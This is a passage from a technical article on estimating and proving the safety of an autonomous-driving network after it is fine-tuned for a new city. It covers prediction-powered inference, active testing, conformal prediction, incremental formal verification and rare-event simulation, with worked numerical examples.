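| Program: acceptable | 368 | 4 |
| Program: failure | 8 | 20 |

The reviewers find 24 failures, or 6.0 per cent. Using the labels alone, the 95 per cent interval is

0.060 ± 1.96 √(0.0564/400) = 6.0 ± 2.3 per cent.

The program reports failures in 28 of the labelled scenes, or 7.0 per cent, so it overstates the rate by 1 percentage point. If it reports failures in 6.5 per cent of the unlabelled scenes, the corrected estimate is 5.5 per cent. The margin now depends mainly on the variance of the difference between program and reviewer, which is 0.0299:

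0.055 ± 1.96 √(0.0299/400 + 0.0608/20,000) = 5.5 ± 1.7 per cent.

The interval runs from 3.8 to 7.2 per cent. Without the program, an interval this narrow would require about 725 labels, a figure that *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls the effective sample size.

When both samples are large, an interval calculated this way will contain the true failure rate at least about 95 per cent of the time, however inaccurate the program is, though a less accurate program makes the interval wider. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), a separate study, also found that the method gives valid intervals. The guarantee requires that the labelled and unlabelled scenes come from the same distribution and that engineers did not develop the program on either set. It applies only to the kind of driving they sampled, so an interval calculated from dry-day scenes does not estimate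 the failure rate in monsoon rain.

A later version, PPI++, gives the predictions less weight if they match the labels poorly. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this can still do worse than using the labels alone, because engineers have to estimate the right weight from the same few labels. For normally distributed data with n labels, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between predictions and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.05 with 400 labels but 0.24 with 20. They also find that using the same labels to set the weight and estimate the rate tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. To avoid this, they split the labels in half, set the weight on one half and estimate the rate on the other, then swap the halves and average the results.

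The program can be a simulator. *Sim2Val* (2025) compared real drives through junctions with simulated reconstructions of them to estimate the closest distance to another vehicle. With the simulations, 138 real episodes gave as narrow an interval as 807 real episodes alone. This distance is much easier to estimate than the rate of a rare failure. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that such methods rely on explicit assumptions and don't provide a general confidence score for simulation results.

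### Choosing which scenes to label

If engineers know where failures are likely, they can label more scenes there. In stratified sampling, they divide the scenes into groups, label a random sample from each and combine the failure rates according to each group's share of driving. With correct shares, the estimate is unbiased, which means that it equals the true rate on average over repeated samples. For a fixed number of labels, the estimate varies least if the number in group g is proportional to

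w_g √[R_g(1 − R_g)],

where w_g is the group's share and R_g its failure rate. This is called Neyman allocation.

Suppose right turns across traffic make up 10 per cent of scenes, and the network fails in 20 per cent of them but in only 0.1 per cent of other scenes. The overall failure rate is 2.1 per cent. With 400 labels chosen at random from all scenes, the margin of error is about ±1.4 percentage points. Neyman allocation puts about 234 labels on right turns and 166 on everything else, which halves the margin to about ±0.7 percentage points.

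But the smaller margin depends on the other scenes being as safe as the engineers supposed. With no failures among 166 labels from those scenes, their true failure rate could still be as high as 1.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Since they make up 90 per cent of driving, they could add 1.6 percentage points to the overall rate. Sampling heavily where the network seems weak is a good way to find faults, but estimating total risk also requires many labels from driving that looks safe.

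In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) introduced a method that chooses scenes one at a time and can use earlier labels to decide which to sample next. A plain average over the chosen scenes would be badly biased. In the same example, if engineers were ten times as likely to draw each right turn as each of the other scenes, they would measure a failure rate of about 10.6 per cent instead of 2.1 per cent.

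To remove the bias, engineers divide each result by the probability of choosing that scene. If they draw M scenes with replacement from a pool of N, and scene i has probability qᵢ on each draw, the estimate is

(1/M) Σ ℓᵢ / (N qᵢ).

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related correction, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, for cases where the selection probabilities change during labelling. It gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate over the pool, as long as every scene has some chance of selection. A failure in a scene that was very unlikely to be selected receives a very large weight and can dominate the estimate.

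An unbiased estimate does not by itself provide a confidence interval. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine active selection with outside predictions and provide confidence intervals that are valid for large samples. They tested the method on tabular data and image classification. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies a related approach to language and multimodal models. Neither paper shows how well these methods work when driving failures are rare and scenes are correlated.

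### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a margin around the network's output instead of estimating how often it fails. Engineers take 400 Singapore scenes not used in training and measure how far the network's planned path was from the human driver's in each. They take the 381st smallest distance, because 0.95 × 401 rounds up to 381. If that distance is 1.6 metres, the human path in a new scene will be within 1.6 metres of the network's plan with at least 95 per cent probability.

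This guarantee holds for any network and any distribution, provided that the old and new scenes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The 95 per cent is an average over possible sets of 400 scenes and over all new scenes. With one particular set, the true share will usually be between about 93 and 97 per cent. The method could also meet the guarantee while failing in every scene with a motorcycle between lanes, if those scenes make up only 2 per cent of driving. Nor does the guarantee rule out collisions, because a path within 1.6 metres of the human's can still hit someone.

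*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the method to labelled scenes from another domain. It weights each Boston distance in proportion to the density ratio w(x) and gives the new Singapore scene its own weight. The guarantee then holds if the correct response to each scene has the same distribution in both cities and engineers know the ratio. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) emphasises the second condition.

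None of the 400 Boston scenes has a motorcycle between lanes. Their total weight is about 392, and a new scene with such a motorcycle has a weight of 200, which is 34 per cent of the combined weight. Because this is more than 5 per cent, the method returns an infinite margin. An infinite margin is useless for driving, but it is safer than relying on the small risk estimate that importance weighting would usually give from the same data. However, if the engineers underestimated the new scene's weight, they could get a finite margin with no valid guarantee.

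The theory also assumes that the target conditions do not depend on the data used to set the margin. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that a different method is needed when they do, which could happen if a company used results from that data to decide where its cars may drive. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if the domains can differ in any way, no number of unlabelled target images is enough to determine the margin each class needs. Setting the margin with labelled Singapore scenes avoids the need for weights.

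### How strong a safety claim can the labels support?

A random sample of labelled Singapore scenes gives the most direct support for a safety claim. If reviewers find no failures in 400 independent scenes, the failure rate is below 0.75 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is exact and needs no assumption about the network, but it still allows up to 750 failures per 100,000 scenes.

Prediction-powered inference can appear to do much better at such low rates, but its usual formula then becomes unreliable. Suppose the program and the reviewers both find no failures in the 400 labelled scenes, and the program reports two in the 20,000 unlabelled scenes. Because the measured disagreement is zero, the formula gives an upper limit of about 24 failures per 100,000 scenes. But the labels are also consistent with the program missing a failure in 1 of every 200 scenes, or 500 per 100,000.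 Engineers need an exact upper limit on the share of scenes in which the program misses a failure, and 400 labels cannot bring that limit below 0.75 per cent. The large-sample intervals for active testing can fail in the same way when the labels contain few or no failures.

These methods can therefore support a claim that a network fails in fewer than a few per cent of scenes in the tested districts and conditions, but not a claim that it fails in only one scene in 100,000. Conformal prediction can support a claim about the distance between the planned and human paths, but engineers would still have to show how that distance relates to safety. Importance weighting can support a claim only when its weights have independent evidence behind them and the source data include plenty of scenes of every important type.

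Confidence scores, agreement between networks and consistency checks are more useful for deciding which scenes to inspect than for measuring performance. An engineer with 20,000 unlabelled scenes could use them to pick the 200 where the network seems least reliable and send those to reviewers. The failures reviewers find can guide the next round of fine-tuning, but those scenes then count as training data and cannot be used as a final test.

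## Can a proof about the old network cover the fine-tuned one?

Testing on a few hundred labelled scenes can show that a network fails in fewer than a few per cent of cases. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the network never gives an unsafe output for any input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has recorded. The proof covers one set of weights, so it no longer applies after fine-tuning. Researchers can often reuse much of it if the weights have changed only slightly, but so far they have done this only with small networks or the last layers of larger ones. A reused proof also keeps the old definition of a safe output, which may be wrong in the new city.

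### What a formal proof establishes

Let D_in be a set of inputs and D_out the set of outputs that engineers consider safe. To verify a network f is to prove that

f(x) is in D_out for every x in D_in.

For example, D_in might contain every slightly brighter or darker version of one road image, and D_out might contain every steering angle within 5 degrees of the correct one.

Most verification tools are built for networks of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each neuron is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs z. An exact solver writes the weights and these on-off choices as constraints, then searches for an input in D_in whose output lies outside D_out. If no such input exists, the property holds. N neurons have up to 2^N on-off combinations, so exact solvers can't handle large networks.

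The alternative is to over-approximate. The tool passes a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates a range for each neuron that contains every value it can take. If the final range lies inside D_out, the property holds. If it doesn't, the network may still be safe, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones. Many tools combine the two approaches in a method called branch and bound. When a range is too wide to prove the property, they split the problem into two cases, such as one neuron being on or off, and calculate tighter ranges for each.

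### Reusing the old proof

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, posed the problem of reusing safety proofs for driving networks that engineers keep fine-tuning. They start with a proof that a network f is safe on a set of inputs D_in. On the road, the car meets inputs outside D_in, which form an additional set Δ_in, and further training with small steps turns f into f′. They ask how much work it then takes to show that f′ is safe on both D_in and Δ_in.

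One reusable part of the old proof is its state abstractions, the sets S₁ to Sₙ that contain the possible values at each of the n layers. The proof showed that the network maps each set into the next and that Sₙ lies inside D_out. So if the weights stay the same, any new input whose values after two layers fall inside S₂ must lead to a safe output.

Cheng and Yan illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and these neurons in its first two layers:

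n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂)

n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃).

When both inputs lie between −1 and 1, n₁ and n₂ are each at most 3 and n₃ is at least 0, so n₄ is at most 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 0 = 12. The old proof covers any value of n₄ up to 12. If the inputs can go up to 1.1, the limits on n₁ and n₂ rise to 3.1 and the limit on n₄ rises to 12.4, so the old proof no longer seems to apply.

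An exact solver, however, finds that n₄ never exceeds 6.2. The interval calculation allowed n₁ and n₂ to be 3.1 at the same time, but n₁ reaches 3.1 only when x₁ is 1.1 and x₂ is −1, and n₂ only when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is 1.1. Whenever one of them is 3.1, the other is 0. Since 6.2 is less than 12, the old proof still holds, and the solver had to examine only two layers.

After fine-tuning, the later layers have changed too, so engineers have to check that each new layer still maps its old set into the next. These checks are small and can run in parallel, but checking layers one at a time can fail unnecessarily. Suppose the inputs stay between −1 and 1 and fine-tuning raises the weight on n₂ from 2 to 3. A check of the second layer alone has to allow for n₁ and n₂ both being 3, which would make n₄ 15, more than the old limit of 12. An exact check of both layers together gives a maximum of 9,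 within the limit. Cheng and Yan therefore also allow checks on groups of layers, which are more precise but take longer.

If one check fails, engineers can compute a larger set for that layer and propagate it through the later layers until the result fits inside one of the old sets. In the worst case it never does, and they have to verify the whole network from the beginning.

The second reusable part is a Lipschitz constant ℓ, which limits how fast the output can change with the input:

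|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ ℓ |x₁ − x₂|, where x₁ and x₂ are now two whole inputs.

In Cheng and Yan's example, a network has two inputs between 1 and 2, its proven output range is 1 to 8, and the safe range is −10 to 10. The input range then grows by 0.01 on every side. The new points farthest from the old set are at the corners, about 0.014 away, which they round up to 0.02. If the Lipschitz constant ℓ is 100, the output can move by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2. The output range widens to between −1 and 10, which is still safe, so no layer needs to be checked again. But the top of that range is already at the safe limit, so enlarging the input range by 0.03 would leave the property unproven. The argument also covers only new inputs, not fine-tuning, because ℓ and the old output range were both established for the old network f, not the fine-tuned network f′.

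The third is a network abstraction, a simpler network whose outputs on D_in include all those of f. If the old proof showed that the simpler network is safe, and engineers can show that its outputs on D_in also include all those of f′, then f′ is safe on D_in too.

### The model-car experiment

Cheng and Yan tested their approach on a one-tenth scale car that follows a track by camera. Its network turns each image into a number between 0 and 1, which sets the horizontal position of the point to drive towards. The convolutional layers extract features from the image, and Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after them because existing tools could not handle the whole network. For D_in, they took the smallest and largest value of each feature over all their data, plus a buffer. When the car met an image with a feature outside these limits, they widened the limits. They fine-tuned the network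 four times in succession, keeping the convolutional weights fixed.

The safety property held every time. The table gives the time to prove it again as a percentage of the original proving time.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger input set, same weights | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Fine-tuned weights | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

The best result, 0.16 per cent, is for a network whose weights had not changed. With fine-tuned weights, the figures range from 4 to 38 per cent. These include only the time taken by the slowest of several parallel checks, so they understate the total computing time. Cheng and Yan attribute the 38 per cent to the first network being quick to verify, which left less time to save.

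The conditions were also much easier than a move from Boston to Singapore. All the networks drove on the same track, and their convolutional layers stayed fixed. If engineers fine-tune those layers too, even the old Boston images produce different features, so the old limits no longer apply.

### Reusing the search

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the record of how a branch-and-bound tool reached its proof. The record is a tree in which each branching splits a problem into two cases and each end point is a case the tool could settle. The paper's tool, IVAN, starts with the old tree instead of working out the splits again, and removes splits that helped little the first time. In the paper's small example, IVAN needs bounds for three cases, compared with nine for a proof from scratch.

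IVAN recalculates the bounds for the new network, so its proof is as reliable as a fresh one. Only the speed depends on how similar the two networks are. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The networks had between 300 and 9,508 neurons. In these tests, the new network was a copy of the old one with its weights rounded to fewer bits, which usually changes behaviour far less than training on a new city does.

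Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random. IVAN was still faster than starting again on all five image classifiers when the changes were 2 per cent, but it was slower on four of them when the changes were 10 per cent. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2 per cent change is larger overall than what fine-tuning usually causes. That may be true of light fine-tuning, but the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. Li and colleagues' planner began to plan much the same path in every scene after a method adjusted about 0.01 per cent of the model.

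*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes that incremental verification assumes the two networks have the same architecture and similar weights. A network fine-tuned with LoRA can have the same architecture as the original, because engineers can add the product BA to the original matrix W.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that clearly outperforms IVAN when the new network violates the property and matches it when the property holds. The improvement is useful after fine-tuning, when a violation is a real possibility. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead reuses information between questions about a single unchanged network.

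*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies stored sets much like Cheng and Yan's state abstractions, but reuses them across many questions about one network. A stored set saves time only if it is wide enough to contain many cases and narrow enough for the tool to prove it safe. These aims conflict when different cases turn different neurons on and off, because the set must then allow both states for many neurons. Each such neuron makes the ranges computed for later layers less precise. In some of the networks studied, reuse was very unlikely to save time. The paper's method, which predicts where reuse will help and avoids it elsewhere, was on average only 1.13 times as fast as earlier reuse methods. Fine-tuning probably involves the same conflict, since a wider set tolerates larger weight changes but is harder to prove safe.

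### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification proves a bound on how far the outputs of f and f′ can differ on the same input. Suppose f(x) = 2x, f′(x) = 2.01x, and x lies between 0 and 10. Their output ranges are 0 to 20 and 0 to 20.1. From these ranges alone, the difference f′ − f could be anything from −20 to 20.1. But for the same x, the difference is 0.01x, which is at most 0.1.

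In a full network, let h and h′ be the values entering a layer in f and f′, W and W′ its weights, and b and b′ its offsets. Before the ReLU, the difference between the two networks is

(W′h′ + b′) − (Wh + b) = W(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h′ + (b′ − b).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the others add the effect of the changed weights and offsets. ReluDiff, which Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020, tracks this difference through both networks together. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates, the tracked difference between two identical networks is exactly zero, whereas computing each network's range separately would allow a nonzero difference.

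Such a limit can extend an old proof to the new weights. In the Lipschitz example, the old outputs ran from 1 to 8 and the safe range was −10 to 10. If f′ never differs from f by more than 2 on the old inputs, f′ is safe on them too.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (*Revisiting Differential Verification*, 2024) tightened these limits with zonotopes, which record how each value depends on the inputs instead of only its lowest and highest values. They compared their tool, VeryDiff, with α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, on networks that had some weights removed and were sometimes retrained afterwards. VeryDiff proved that the outputs stayed within a set distance in 150 aircraft cases and 352 handwritten-digit cases, compared with 121 and 175 for α,β-CROWN. On the digits, however, α,β-CROWN found more cases where the outputs differed too much (110 against 62).

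Tracking the difference did not help prove that two networks always make the same choice. If the old network scores "brake" and "continue" almost equally, a tiny difference could make the new one choose differently. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the old network's confidence is at least δ. At δ = 0.9, the old network's preferred option outscores every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so a small difference can't change the choice. In tests on networks for particle physics, VeryDiff proved 77 properties of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

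A proof like this could show that fine-tuning has preserved an important behaviour. For example, engineers might try to prove that whenever the Boston network assigns at least 90 per cent confidence to braking, the fine-tuned network brakes as well. But the networks should not agree everywhere, because the correct path for a right turn differs between the two cities.

### Limiting the changes in advance

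Engineers can also do the proof before fine-tuning. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each weight. Any network whose weights all stay within their ranges keeps a required average accuracy on the old task. If fine-tuning pushes a weight outside its range, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed value. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method engineers use.

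The calculated bounds become looser with each layer, so in a deep network the early layers may be allowed to change so little that they are effectively frozen. In an experiment with ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, the group fine-tuned only the last layer. Because they measure accuracy on a sample, the guarantee must also include a margin for sampling error. One version of this margin is √[ln(1/β)/(2N)], where N is the number of held-out examples and β is the probability of error. For 10,000 examples at 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, which is far too large for a claim about rare failures.

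For a Boston network, this method would bound R_S(f′), the fine-tuned network's failure rate in Boston. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state that the guarantee does not depend on how well the updated network performs its new task. Tight limits on the weights could prevent the network from learning to drive in Singapore.

### What the proof says about the new city

All these methods keep the old safety property, which may be wrong in the new domain. For example, a rule to keep to the right of the centre line is wrong where traffic drives on the left. Engineers must therefore check each property against local traffic rules before they reuse its proof.

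Defining D_in is harder still. Nobody can write "a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb" as a list of limits on pixel values. If engineers allow every possible image, the solver finds violations in images that no camera would record, such as ones without texture. Engineers usually compromise by proving local robustness, which means that small changes to the pixels of a recorded image cause only small changes in the output. But changing each pixel by 1 per cent will not turn an empty crossing into one with a pedestrian on it, so the proof covers little beyond the scenes engineers have already recorded.

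Even local robustness can be too hard to prove. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network with 234,136 weights to find the centre of a Lego road in small grey images. One verifier returned an inconclusive answer, and three others stopped with errors, two of them because they did not support the network's operations. They found that α,β-CROWN, which has won recent editions of the field's annual competition, could not handle a network that outputs coordinates without modification. (Eight teams entered the 2025 edition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.)

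A sixth tool did give limits. When each pixel of a normalised image could change by 0.001, the limits on the horizontal position of the road centre were 9 and 107, in an image 112 pixels wide. At 0.01, they spanned the whole image. Bukhari and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to small changes, but over-approximation alone could produce limits this wide.

One reply is to state the property in terms of features near the output instead of pixels. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, using a network from Audi that computes the next point for a car to drive towards. They trained a small classifier to tell from these features whether the road bends right. An exact solver then searched for feature values that the classifier labels as a right-hand bend but that make the network suggest steering far to the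 left. The proof covers only the last layers, which keeps its size manageable.

To exclude unrealistic features, Cheng and colleagues limited the search to the range of values seen in training images from a section of the German A9 motorway. The result is an assume-guarantee proof, which guarantees the output only while the features stay within that range. A monitor in the car can check this assumption during driving. They proved that the network would never suggest steering far to the left on a right-hand bend, but they could not prove that it would never suggest going straight on.

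The proof also depends on the classifier, because it doesn't cover images in which the classifier misses a right-hand bend. In Singapore, engineers would have to measure how often this happens in a random sample of labelled local images. They would also have to widen the range of features to include Singapore scenes and try the proof again.

Some properties may be impossible to state this way. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise traffic in the adjacent lanes, but it did little better than chance, probably because the features near the output no longer contained that information. The most important property for a right turn across traffic in Singapore concerns vehicles in adjacent lanes.

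Another option is to leave the large network unverified and prove properties of a small, separate safety component. It could take the car's speed v and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, and brake if that distance is less than

v t + v²/(2a),

where t is the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, this comes to 13.3 metres. With only two inputs, engineers can state D_in exactly, and fine-tuning the driving network leaves the component and its proof unchanged. The collision-avoidance networks that Ugare and colleagues verified show that proofs are feasible at this scale. Each has 300 neurons.

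The component still has to suit local conditions. If a wet road reduces deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 17.5 metres to stop, and a component set for 13.3 metres would brake too late even though it meets its specification. The component also relies on the measured distance. If the perception system misses a motorcycle, the component receives no distance to act on. A proof about its braking rule cannot show how often the perception system will miss one in Singapore.

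## What can simulation show about the target?

In simulation, engineers can run the whole fine-tuned network through thousands of situations with motorcycles without anyone getting hurt when it fails. Simulation is good for finding faults and comparing versions of a network. It can also produce a failure rate for driving in the simulator. That rate is evidence about Singapore only if the situations occur about as often in the simulator as in Singapore and if the network behaves in them as it would on the road.

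### Where the scenarios come from

In scenario-based testing, engineers run the system through chosen situations instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual levels of description. A functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "a motorcycle cuts in front of the car in slow traffic", and an abstract scenario puts it in machine-readable form. A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, such as a motorcycle speed of 10 to 40 km/h and a gap of 2 to 20 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so a simulator can run it.

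For a move to Singapore, the best source of scenarios is local recordings. A program can search them for every moment when a vehicle enters the car's lane, measure the speeds and the gap, and count how often each combination occurs. A map adds junctions that no test car has visited, including every right turn across oncoming traffic, but it doesn't show how people drive there. Crash reports cover dangerous situations that a few hundred hours of recording would probably miss, but they leave out the times the same situation ended safely, so they can't show how often it occurs.

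Engineers then vary the parameters, either on a grid or by drawing values from a distribution fitted to the recordings. In a review of ways to reduce road testing, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe how de Gelder and colleagues turn the results into a rate. They list the scenario types in the operating conditions, estimate how often each occurs per hour, simulate the system's response, and add up the expected failures:

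failures per hour = Σ (occurrences per hour of type i) × (failure probability in type i).

Suppose a car in Singapore makes six right turns across traffic per hour and fails in 1 of 100,000 of them. It also meets two close cut-ins per hour and fails in 1 of 20,000. Together, these two types of event contribute 0.00016 failures per hour, or one every 6,250 hours. This total excludes failures in any type of event that nobody listed.

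### What coverage means

Coverage measures how much of the range of possible driving situations a set of scenarios includes. Within one type of scenario, it can refer to the range of parameter values tested. Six parameters with ten values each give a million concrete scenarios, so engineers often use a coarser grid and assume the system's behaviour changes smoothly between the grid points. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that this assumption does not hold in general. For example, a network might detect a pedestrian at 12 metres and at 14 but miss her at 13, where she lines up with a lamp post.

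Coverage can also refer to the scenario types themselves. If a type makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, 20,000 independently recorded scenarios have a 14 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Recording more scenarios may not add the missing types if, for example, the test cars never drive in heavy rain. Researchers have proposed several measures of type coverage, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for how much is enough.

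Zhao and colleagues point out that even complete coverage by some measure leaves the failure probability unknown. On a checklist, a situation that occurs every day counts the same as one that occurs once a decade.

### Searching for failures

Engineers can also use an algorithm to search for failures. It scores each simulated run, for example by the shortest time to collision, and changes the parameters to make the next run more dangerous. In adaptive stress testing, one form of this search, a learning algorithm chooses disturbances moment by moment during a run, such as a pedestrian's next step or an error in a sensor reading. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for unlikely disturbances, which steers it towards relatively plausible failures.

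A single failure shows that the network has a fault in the simulator. Engineers can run the same scenario on the original network to see whether the fault is new. But the number of failures a search finds depends on how good the search algorithm is, so it doesn't measure how often the network would fail in traffic. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the network is safe, either.

Finding more faults does not always make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of these could matter less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

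A model adapted from software testing compares random tests, drawn in proportion to how often scenarios occur in real driving, with tests spread over chosen scenario types. In an invented example that uses the model, engineers have 5,000 tests and 50 scenario types, and the network has one fault, which affects only one type.

| Affected type | Failure rate within the type | Chance that random tests miss the fault | Chance that 100 tests of each type miss it |
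|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of driving | 1 in 10 | 61% | less than 0.01% |
| 20% of driving | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 90% |

Testing by type is far better at finding the fault in the rare situation, while random testing is better at finding the fault in the common one. The fault in the common situation also causes twice as many failures on the road. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. A team that has just fine-tuned a network has good reason to use both, since fine-tuning can damage the skills needed in rare situations as well as common ones.

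### Estimating a failure rate

Plain random simulation can estimate a failure rate, but it takes about 1/(pε²) runs to estimate a probability p with a relative error of ε, which is a huge number when failures are rare. Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and giving each one a smaller weight. Reweighting Boston recordings works the same way, except that engineers using a simulator can choose which situations to run more often.

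Suppose, with invented figures, that a motorcycle cuts in at less than 5 metres in 0.1 per cent of scenarios, and that the network fails in 5 per cent of these and never otherwise. The true failure rate is then 5 per 100,000 scenarios. In 10,000 random runs, engineers should expect an average of 0.5 failures, which is too few to estimate the rate.

Now they make half of the 10,000 runs close cut-ins. About 250 of those 5,000 runs end in failure. Each gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, because close cut-ins are 500 times as common in the test as on the road. The estimate is

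(250 × 0.002) / 10,000 = 0.00005,

or 5 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 6 per cent of that value. Random simulation would need about 5 million runs to be as precise.

The estimate can be too low if the network fails in a way the engineers did not expect. Suppose the network also fails in 1 of 10,000 ordinary scenarios, which raises the true rate to about 15 per 100,000. There is a 61 per cent chance that the 5,000 ordinary runs contain no such failure. The estimate would then still be about 5 per 100,000, with a narrow margin of error that excludes the true rate.

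*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to complete driving systems, including one that drove from rendered camera images. Each test put the system among five other vehicles on a 2-kilometre stretch of motorway. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a set threshold. The algorithm simulates a batch of scenarios, picks out the most dangerous 1 per cent or so, shifts the sampling distribution towards them, and repeats.

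The algorithm learned to box in the tested car and raise the speed of the vehicles behind it by 20 per cent. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation. The simulator ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, so the group estimates an overall speed-up over road testing of 10 to 300 times per processor.

Importance sampling improved precision only modestly for the rarest events. With 100,000 runs of a system that relied on laser range-finding, it gave an estimate of 2.0 ± 0.9 per 100,000, while random simulation gave 2.0 ± 1.4. Importance sampling gave the lower estimate in seven of the paper's eight comparisons with the largest random sample. In one comparison for the camera-based system, it gave 19 per 100,000 against 43, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. Chance may explain this pattern, because the comparisons reuse the same runs, but the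 pattern would also be expected if the algorithm rarely sampled some kinds of failure.

The definition of danger also affected the results. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which made it shorter for sideswipes than for front or rear collisions. The algorithm therefore produced many sideswipes.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) later reported much larger gains, with evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as in ordinary traffic. They trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations, using only the safety-critical moments of each run. Some of their tests put a real car on a test track among simulated vehicles.

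Extreme value analysis is another option, and it works on both road and simulation data. Engineers record how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the most dangerous ones, and extend it to estimate how often collisions would occur. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues obtained collision estimates consistent with traffic statistics from far less driving than a conventional test would need, though the results depended heavily on the measure of closeness. The method assumes that near misses and collisions have the same causes. A network that brakes slightly late fits that assumption, but one that usually stops in good time and occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian may cause few near misses before it hits someone.

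### A traffic model fitted to the wrong city

Every such estimate depends on how often the simulated situations occur in reality. O'Kelly and colleagues learned the other vehicles' behaviour from video of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They acknowledge that the estimated probability is meaningful only if the traffic model can be estimated well, but argue that their method can still find dangerous scenarios if the model is inaccurate.

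A model fitted to Boston traffic may get the frequencies wrong in Singapore. In the motorcycle example, if close cut-ins make up 1 per cent of scenarios there instead of 0.1, the failure rate is 50 per 100,000 instead of 5. Engineers can correct this without new simulations by changing the weight from 0.002 to 0.02, but they have to measure the new frequency in Singapore. If 20 of 2,000 recorded scenarios are close cut-ins, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent. The failure rate could then be anywhere from 30 to 77 per 100,000, and more simulation would not narrow that range.

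Situations missing from the recordings are harder to correct for. If no motorcycle passed between lanes in the Boston recordings, the traffic model may never produce that maneuver, and then neither a failure search nor importance sampling will test the network on it. The Boston network did not learn from such situations either, so a simulator based on the same recordings tends to omit the cases for which the network is least prepared.

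### Does the simulator match the road?

Even with the right scenarios, the simulated images, vehicle and road may differ from the real ones. Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too inaccurate for simulation to fully replace road testing. They also note that small errors can grow during a run.

The most direct check is to run the same network in both settings. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella did this in *Mind the Gap!* (2022) with a small-scale physical car and a faithful simulated copy, and still found important differences between the two.

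Two simulators can also give conflicting results, as NAVSIM v2 and HUGSIM did for the same planners. If a fine-tuned network passes in one simulator and fails in another, at least one result doesn't match how the network would drive on the road, but engineers need real driving to find out which.

Replaying recorded sensor data avoids artificial images. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this is common practice when only the software has changed, as it has after fine-tuning. Replay doesn't work if the cameras have moved, and it is still an open-loop test, because the recording can't show what the car would have seen from a different path.

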